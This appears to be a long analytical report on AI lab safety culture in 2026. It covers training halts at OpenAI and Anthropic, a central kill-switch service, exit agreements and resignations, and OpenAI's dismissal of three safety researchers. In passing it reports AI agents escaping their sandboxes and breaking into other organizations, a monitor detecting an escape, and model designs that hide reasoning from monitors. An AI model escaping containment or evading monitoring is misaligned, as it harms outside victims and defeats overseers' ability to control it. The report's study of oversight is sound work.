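On 30 November Dario Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company has moved more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of the announcement, adds that Anthropic has paused general releases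 of new frontier models until it is better at spotting misuse. Anthropic also has to wait 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to help with research on its successors, except for safety work.

At the start of December, OpenAI was training its best models again and Anthropic was holding back its next one. OpenAI had also built a permission check into its computers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central service from which a model's software must get permission before producing each answer. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. Once someone decides to stop a job, it ends within 35 seconds, and a monitoring model can also trigger a stop. If the service fails, the models it controls stop too.

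This removes a practical obstacle, since on-call staff could now halt a suspicious test in under a minute. But in June they advised letting the test run, and a faster switch would not have changed that advice.

### Working culture or damage control

The halts may show that the labs' safety culture works, because the labs gave up time and money when they saw danger. They may also show the opposite, because the labs seem to have acted only after their models had harmed outsiders and the public had found out.

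The summer halts fit the second reading best. OpenAI had continued through three internal warnings before the breach, and Anthropic halted work after its models had broken into other organizations. The later halts fit it less well. OpenAI's own monitor detected the September escape, OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, and Anthropic says no incident prompted its November delay. OpenAI had also suspended internal use of its long-task model over failures it found itself. It described that episode in July, so the suspension probably came before the breach became public.

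Public pressure may still have influenced all the later decisions. By late September journalists were reporting on escapes that OpenAI had missed, so another accident would have been far more embarrassing than one in May. Anthropic announced its delay together with a call for legislation, which gave it a reason to look careful. None of this makes the halts insincere. The Navy created SUBSAFE only after 129 people had died, and the program was valuable because the Navy kept enforcing it for decades after the public had stopped paying attention.

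The halts were also decisions by senior leaders, so they provide little evidence about whether a junior engineer could stop a run. A lab could publish how often staff below executive level stopped work, how long each stop lasted and how many turned out to be false alarms. If nobody had stopped anything in a year of frontier training, that would be a bad sign.

### Whether stopping alone helps careless rivals

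Anthropic's case for dropping its pledge depends on the claim that if one lab stops alone, less careful competitors will take the lead. How far competitors advance during a stop depends on its length. At the four-month doubling rate, the time horizon of their models grows by about 6% in 11 days, 8% in two weeks and 27% in six weeks.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay would use up at most about a quarter of a six-month lead. Anthropic could lose first place among American companies without a Chinese company taking the lead. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors were not alarmed, though many things can move a share price in a single day.

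The argument also assumes that rivals are less careful. OpenAI says its pause hurt it competitively, and that it did not know whether other labs had comparable standards. Every lab can believe it is more careful than the others, but they can't all be right. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also escaped their tests. A company that assumes the worst about its rivals will find a reason to continue, regardless of what those rivals are doing.

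When one lab pauses, its rivals may or may not follow. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which suggests that OpenAI's halts had not persuaded it to wait. But two months after OpenAI's second halt, Anthropic delayed its next model. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI, or both companies may have responded separately to the same dangers.

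Competition is a much weaker excuse for carrying on when the danger is inside the lab's own systems. If a lab's agents are about to break into another company, it doesn't help the victim that a competitor might have built similar agents a month later. A short halt to repair a sandbox is therefore easy to defend, even when nobody else stops. The argument from competition is strongest against a long halt with no clear end, in which a careful lab could lose its customers, researchers and influence over the rules. The US Navy also had a rival when it lost the submarine Thresher during the Cold War. It limited how deep its submarines could dive while it checked them, but it did not withdraw the fleet.

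If competition deters labs from long halts, a rule that binds every lab would help more than a pledge from one. Amodei now says voluntary action by single companies will not be enough. He wants authorities to be able to block unsafe releases, and he wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors. OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared standards so that careful companies do not fall behind.

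Critics fear that established companies would write such rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never addresses how to align the officials who would control it. The Navy dealt with a similar problem by dividing the power to approve a submarine among people with different duties. OpenAI's proposal does not yet settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

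## Exit agreements, resignations and public warnings

An engineer whose objection has failed at every level can stay and keep arguing, or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman compared these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). If a bakery's bread gets worse, customers can complain, which he called voice, or buy elsewhere, which he called exit. The customers who care most about bread may leave first, and the baker then loses the people most likely to complain. Loyalty keeps some of them longer, and the baker has more reason to listen if they might still leave.

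Hirschman also noticed that some people can't fully exit. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. Similarly, a researcher who fears that AI could kill everyone is no safer after changing jobs. Such a person may still resign to stop contributing or to speak more freely. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign away much of that freedom.

### OpenAI's departure agreements

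On 17 May 2024, Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), which revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement. Departing staff had to promise never to criticize the company, and they could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) adds that the promise covered criticism based on public facts.

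Companies sometimes offer departing staff extra money for a promise like this, but OpenAI instead offered to let them keep what was already theirs. The secrecy clause also made it hard for job applicants and current staff to find out what they would have to sign when they left.

Vox published a termination letter, quoted by Hasnain, that required people to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. Windows Central reports that some people who had recently left had no more than seven days. According to Business Insider, the documents also gave OpenAI broad power to stop former staff from selling their equity. That power was a serious threat in itself because OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their stakes on a stock exchange.

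Equity can discourage criticism even when no contract forbids it. In July, Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who could not yet sell his stake. He called it a "huge proportion of my net worth" and said he was stressed about what would happen to it. Nobody had threatened him, but anyone in his position has a financial reason not to damage the company.

### What Daniel Kokotajlo could have lost

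Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. He refused to sign the departure agreement, risking equity that AIWI puts at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

If Kokotajlo's $2 million in equity was 85% of his family's wealth, the family had about $2.35 million in total and would have had $350,000 left without it. If he had thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would cancel the equity, his expected loss would have been $1 million, nearly three times the rest of the family's wealth.

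Almost all the benefit of speaking would have gone to other people. If a warning had a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a $10 billion loss, its expected value to society would be $10 million, five times what Kokotajlo stood to lose. An employee who cared only about money would still sign the exit agreement.

Kokotajlo refused the second agreement and so kept the right to say that he distrusted OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still restricted what he could publish about what he had seen there.

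### The apology and the release

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized the day after the Vox article. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". OpenAI then removed the promise from its standard papers and released former staff from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. It also said it would never take away vested equity, even from people who had not signed, so Kokotajlo kept the equity he thought he had given up.

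Vox obtained company documents that Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* says the documents suggest that Altman knew about the provision. His signature shows that he had the chance to know, but executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely.

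Altman's point that OpenAI never used the provision is a weak defence, because OpenAI had no reason to take equity from people who signed out of fear and stayed silent.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI released everyone. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* doubts it because so few people had confirmed their release. AIWI cites a LessWrong post saying that the agreements had bound more than 500 people and that only five of them had publicly confirmed their release. But most people have no reason to announce their release, and the secrecy clause discouraged those who had one. Even after being released, one former employee asked OpenAI's HR department for permission to mention the old agreement.

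Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so another lab could offer its staff similar terms. A court might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to risk a lawsuit to find out. Some whistleblowers reported OpenAI's agreements to the securities regulator that summer.

### Jan Leike's resignation

In the same week as the Vox article, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought the company should spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and safety. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had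 promised it 20% of what the company had secured by mid-2023.

Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. But OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic, where he continued similar research. The field of AI safety therefore lost little when he left, but OpenAI lost one of the few critics senior enough to ask its leaders for more computing power, the kind of loss Hirschman worried about.

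### What the Right to Warn signatories wanted

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal acts, but many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. William Saunders, who signed it, explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the aim was to let staff get concerns addressed without having to trust the company alone to handle them.

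They made four requests, and labs have met them only in part:

| Request in 2024 | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no threats to vested equity | OpenAI has dropped both from its standard papers, but Meta enforces a non-disparagement agreement |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic accept anonymous reports, but these usually go first to people inside the company |
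| Freedom to raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Some staff criticize their employers openly under their own names, but OpenAI has also searched internal messages for the sources of leaks |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risk after other routes have failed | None of the published policies promises this |

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee might misjudge whether the other routes have failed, or reveal a weakness that attackers could use. Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions about safety. The signatories agreed that once an adequate anonymous internal process existed, they would use it first, but they and the companies could still disagree about what counts as adequate. OpenAI's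 firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 and its dismissals in October 2026 both involved disputes over confidential information.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the group's public allegations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might have prevented them from saying more. Outsiders could not tell whether the signatories were holding back evidence or had little to report.

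### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, 1,134 employees of AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* adds that they did not call for a stop or a pause. More than 1,300 people had signed by September.

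akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the first day's list. It has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By the next day OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies, according to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

So the signatories were mostly not defying their employers. Earlier in the year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter that did pressure their own companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they urged both companies to resist American military demands for looser limits on AI, while the companies were reportedly negotiating over military work.

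Fortune attributes the later pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to the July statement. The security incidents look like a much bigger cause, because OpenAI made restarting its training conditional on better isolation and monitoring, whereas the signatories had asked for help from governments.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon signed the July statement as an Anthropic employee and resigned six weeks later, on 8 September. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, partly because he thought it was more open about safety. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he told his bosses about his worries and considered a safety role, but decided that even that role would make him "complicit in the race".

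On X he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translates his posts into Turkish, includes his explanation of why they carry on. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, while those at Anthropic understood it well but expected nobody else to act responsibly, and so felt they had to develop the technology first.

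Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that Coxon found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but thought no company could develop AGI responsibly without government action or a coordinated slowdown. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. His complaint was about where the race would lead, so Anthropic's past conduct cannot show whether he is right.

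Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Unlike in Kokotajlo's case, the company had not made the equity depend on Coxon's silence. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, but he still holds equity in OpenAI.

Anthropic did not immediately comment on the resignation, but some of its staff did. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, writing that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He also stressed that today's models pose a relatively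 low risk, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026) quotes him saying that companies "run on a startup mindset: move fast, break things, fix them later". He thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, and said this could end in extinction. This estimate gives no probability for extinction, so it is not directly comparable with Hubinger's.

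Coxon told the council that a "kill switch" for dangerous AI might help for a while but would not be enough, and he asked for a slowdown in developing the most advanced models. Anthropic's Logan Graham said the company welcomed "smart regulation". OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer declined to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that Dwyer said it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. But the size of the risk does matter to anyone deciding how long a pause would be justified.

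The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* reports that Jensen Huang and President Trump dismissed such fears as trivial and as a "hoax".

### What leaving achieves

Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and senators from both the American left and right responded to it. Amodei had warned about similar dangers for years, and Hubinger offered a more precise estimate than Coxon while keeping his job. Coxon's warning seems to have drawn attention mainly because he gave up his career over the dangers.

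The attention also gave officials a chance to question the companies. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked Coxon to testify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after her office warned they could face subpoenas. But the council was already considering AI bills, and had other reasons to hold a hearing after a summer of security incidents.

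But a former employee's knowledge soon becomes outdated. Coxon could describe Anthropic's models as of September 2026, but not the ones that replace them. He also can't attend the meeting where someone decides whether to start the next training run.

His former colleagues may find it harder to object without him. Suppose four people on a team doubt a launch, and each has a 30% chance of saying so, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. If two of them resign and their replacements have no doubts, it falls to 1 − 0.7^2, or 51%. In practice, the effect could be larger, since people find it easier to object when someone else has already done so. But a well-publicized resignation could encourage those who remain to speak up.

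Whether a researcher should leave depends partly on their job. If Anthropic can easily replace a pretraining researcher, one resignation does little to slow the lab or reduce its safety work. A safety researcher who resigns may take away a skill the lab badly needs. The argument for staying is therefore stronger for Hubinger than for Coxon, as long as the lab's leaders act on what its safety researchers find.

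Resignations seem to achieve the most when a single company can make the change the person wants. OpenAI changed its exit agreements within days of the Vox article. Jack Poulson, according to AIWI, spent about a month asking for answers inside Google about a censored search engine for China, then resigned and campaigned against it. Google eventually dropped the project. Coxon, by contrast, wants an industry-wide slowdown, which Anthropic could not deliver alone even if it agreed with him.

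AIWI studied six named whistleblowers at AI and technology companies, all of whom had tried internal channels first, and found some change at the company in every case. This is weak evidence that whistleblowing usually brings change, because AIWI chose the six from more than 70 cases, and people are more likely to remember a whistleblower who changed something. Some of the six suffered greatly for speaking up. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remained out of work.

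Some staff stay and talk to journalists anonymously, which lets them keep their access and income. AIWI found 16 such cases between March 2025 and February 2026, six of them at OpenAI. This has become riskier. AIWI reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories based on leaks with internal messages, emails and documents to identify who had access to the information.

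### How much weight the warnings deserve

The suspicion that labs exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful doesn't explain Coxon's behaviour well, since he gave up his Anthropic equity and attacked the company as irresponsible. It is more plausible for executives, who can warn about AI while continuing to sell it. But if they were exaggerating for effect, they would probably sound more worried in public than in private. Coxon says senior people tone down their fears for the press, and Samuel Marks, who still works at Anthropic, says concern tends to increase with seniority. Both are relying on private conversations that outsiders can't check. Evidence that warnings help a company's sales would not show that the danger is invented, since sincere warnings may help sales too.

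People who resign are also unlikely to be typical. If 1% of a lab's 5,000 employees held an extreme view, that would be 50 people, any of whom could make headlines by leaving. A single resignation is therefore weak evidence of what most staff believe. Coxon may be less unusual than some, since he worked on building models, and his former colleague Will DePue called him a "normal researcher". The people who stay are a biased sample too, because they include those with the most equity and those least troubled by the work.

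How typical someone is matters much less when they report a fact. If one eccentric engineer says the monitors were off last night, a colleague can check the logs. Coxon mostly offered a judgment about the future, so it matters more how many well-informed people share that judgment and why.

The July statement is better evidence that concern is widespread, but each signature is weaker evidence of conviction than a resignation, because signing a letter alongside the chief executive is much less risky. Signatories could also agree that governments should have the means to slow AI without believing that the labs are reckless. Because they chose to take part, the statement can't show what share of all staff agree. Almost a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have feared consequences at work, even though two of the largest employers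 on the list endorsed the statement within a day.

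## The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026 and the limits of confidentiality

Two months after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Wang had signed the statement and, according to the three, coined the term "pacing". The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October 2026. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny sharing anything confidential. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni's view that the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

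### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", though he also worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks the company was investigating the leak. The Journal published the fullest account of what followed, which Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

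OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Balesni says investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. In September, security staff called in the three and some colleagues, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

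Greenblatt had a legitimate reason to talk to OpenAI's staff, because METR had contracted him to help read the logs of the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI had made Korbak the technical contact for that work. Korbak says they talked on both OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal. Balesni had drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving confidential information to The Information.

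The three have each given their own account of the reasons they heard:

| | Korbak | Balesni | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at OpenAI | Monitoring models' reasoning; technical contact for METR | Alignment tests and monitoring; part of the breach investigation | Co-led the safety cases programme |
| Reason they report hearing | How he communicated with METR, and his use of "unsanctioned channels" | Talking too much to outside safety groups, with a hint that he had leaked secrets | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email |
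| Their answer | Talking to METR was his job | He had permission and kept his managers informed | She had the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by mistake |
| OpenAI's comment | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason | The same | The access itself was not the problem |

OpenAI broadened its public explanation without making it more specific. In its first statement, quoted by Common Dreams, the company accused the three of mishandling information "outside established company procedures". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that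 the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons.

### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has not published evidence that any of the three gave confidential information to an outsider. It may have such evidence and a good reason to withhold it, since describing a leaked secret could spread it further. But it could name the rule each person broke, and the date, without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

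The researchers' accounts have gaps too. Korbak and Balesni cannot produce messages that have disappeared. The permission Balesni describes and Wang's requests to IT should be in OpenAI's records, but outsiders cannot search them. The three say that they do not know who spoke to The Information and that they had no motive to do so themselves, because the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. That is plausible but not conclusive, since someone worried about Astra's design might also want the public to know about it.

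The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If 60% of innocent researchers and 90% of leakers would use it with an outside contact, finding it multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. An investigator who had put the chance of guilt at 10% should then raise it to only about 14%. Using the setting could still have broken a company rule, and it made an innocent explanation harder to check.

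Wang's case should be easier to settle. OpenAI reportedly told her that she had accessed the executive's email repeatedly, while she says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The mail system's logs may show how often she opened the executive's messages but not necessarily why, since she says her phone mixed the two inboxes without marking which was which.

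### The letter, the reply and Congress

On 8 October Korbak and the other two published their letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to stop making models harder to monitor while it still depended on monitoring, and to set clear rules for working with external safety organizations. They said the firings had left colleagues unsure what was allowed.

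OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the breach went beyond what the letter described (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They agreed that preserving monitorability needs a commitment from the whole industry, and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. They also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. That promise is hard to reconcile with Wang's dismissal if her account is complete, so OpenAI presumably believes it isn't. The reply did not cover how staff may talk to outsiders.

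Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November. According to Constantin, they wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. These are mostly the right questions, though the lawmakers had already called the three "apparent whistleblowers", a description that is part of the dispute. The promise would also need limits, because it could otherwise protect someone who gave a competitor a model's design and claimed it was safety information.

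On 31 August, OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar. According to a follow-up from Casar's office, the reply pointed to the work of METR and Redwood. About a month after that reply, OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact. The House Democrats complained that the reply had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. No answer to the October letter appears to have become public, and a letter from individual members of Congress does not have the force of a subpoena.

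California may have more success in getting information. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him blaming an internal culture that puts rapid development ahead of safety. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. A court has yet to test these allegations, but the lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal records, which might show how managers treated staff who raised alarms.

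### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team. Most of the details come from Aschenbrenner himself, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent three outside researchers a document about preparing for AGI, after removing what he considered sensitive. He said staff often shared safety ideas this way. When he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

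Aschenbrenner had also annoyed OpenAI's leaders by complaining about security. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which warned that China could infiltrate the company. Reuters reported in November 2026 that he gave it to some board members after an outsider hacked OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. Aschenbrenner says he received a formal warning for going to the board, and later heard that the memo was why OpenAI was dismissing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

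In both disputes, staff shared safety work with outsiders, thought they had removed the secrets, and believed they were following normal practice. Aschenbrenner says he learned which document and which line OpenAI objected to, so outsiders can judge how serious the offence was. The researchers dismissed in 2026, however, say they never received a written explanation.

OpenAI had about two and a half years between the two disputes to write down who could approve such sharing. It says its policies were clear, but Korbak and colleagues say staff were still developing the policies for the Hugging Face investigation while carrying it out. If OpenAI had a clear rule by then, quoting it would strongly counter their claim.

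### Why labs need secrets

OpenAI has good reasons to worry about spies. In October, a Saudi engineer was charged with planting a recorder in a conference room, allegedly hidden in toilet paper. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. He has not been convicted, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

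Other companies have similar problems. In January a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets on behalf of China. In October a security startup said it had broken into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user records.

Model architecture, the design of a model's internal calculations, is particularly hard to protect because an engineer could explain the main idea in a few minutes of conversation. A frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, take up a very large file, so security staff can watch for anyone copying it. Secrecy may even help safety when an architecture makes models more capable but harder to monitor, because a leak could encourage competitors to copy it.

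Reuters reported that the staff who had warned for years about weak security took their concerns to OpenAI's top leaders and board. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, whose complexity may have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now search that much code easily. OpenAI says it holds much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights.

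Some of these warnings were also relevant to AI safety. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes. Employees often modified the tools, and the changes were not always checked for new vulnerabilities. The staff were worried about outsiders breaking in, but similar weaknesses can also allow AI agents to escape their sandboxes. OpenAI says it now conducts regular reviews. In July, however, another security company, Hacktron AI, said its researchers had broken into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared repository.

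A lab therefore has to listen to staff who think it shares too much and to staff who think it shares too little. Aschenbrenner belonged to both groups, since he wanted tighter security but also sent safety ideas to outsiders for comment. Stricter rules about evaluators would not have stopped Hacktron or the engineer with the recorder, who allegedly used an employee's access to the building and internal tools.

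### What OpenAI and Anthropic let evaluators see

Safety researchers need outsiders because colleagues may share their assumptions or depend on the same managers. An outside evaluator has to talk to staff to learn which logs are worth reading, but if nobody has said what staff may discuss, an ordinary conversation can later look like misconduct. Suppose a bakery asks an assistant to show an electrician how the slicer works, then dismisses her for telling an outsider about its equipment. The bakery may need to keep its recipes secret, but the assistant has to know beforehand whether the slicer's wiring is secret too.

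During METR's investigation of the breach, OpenAI's managers disagreed about where that line should be. Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he raised concerns that METR would not get enough access. METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring in a separate pilot, and METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

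On 12 September Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November. The terms differ considerably:

| | OpenAI's study of the breach, August | OpenAI and Apollo, November | Anthropic and METR, October |
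|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the arrangement | Three researchers for six days | Six people for four months | "Employee-like access", with office space and company hardware |
| Contact with staff | Korbak was the technical contact | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Anthropic told staff to share information, apart from some categories |
| Main exclusions | Events before 26 June and OpenAI's own investigation | Internal Slack | Model architectures and other categories with a high risk of leaking |

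Anthropic's terms are much more generous, but they exclude the subject that worried the three researchers at OpenAI. The rules would let METR have a desk at the company, but staff should not explain a new architecture that makes a model harder to monitor. METR could still measure how much of the model's reasoning remained readable, which matters more once the model exists, but it would find it harder to object while engineers were still choosing the design. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its assessment of AI research at the company.

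OpenAI's November terms contain some useful protections. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

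The limits on talking to employees are more serious. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the internal Slack, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of access to unfinished versions of models, source code and monitoring systems. That is a lot of technical evidence, but an engineer who is not on the approved list cannot take a substantive worry to Apollo without OpenAI finding out, so Apollo is not much use for reporting it confidentially.

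Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broader survey, but will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

The three dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to end or restrict METR's work. OpenAI did not end it. Whether the firing led to restrictions is harder to judge, but it probably didn't, because Balesni says evaluators were already negotiating for small improvements in access during the week he left. The dismissals may still make staff less willing to test the limits of the restrictions.

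### What clear rules would contain

A lab could give staff a recorded channel for talking to each evaluator, and tell them in writing whether they may use any other. The records would protect honest employees by letting them prove what they had said. But if managers can read everything, staff are unlikely to use the channel to tell an evaluator that a manager is hiding an incident. An outside body could hold the records and open them only when someone makes a specific allegation.

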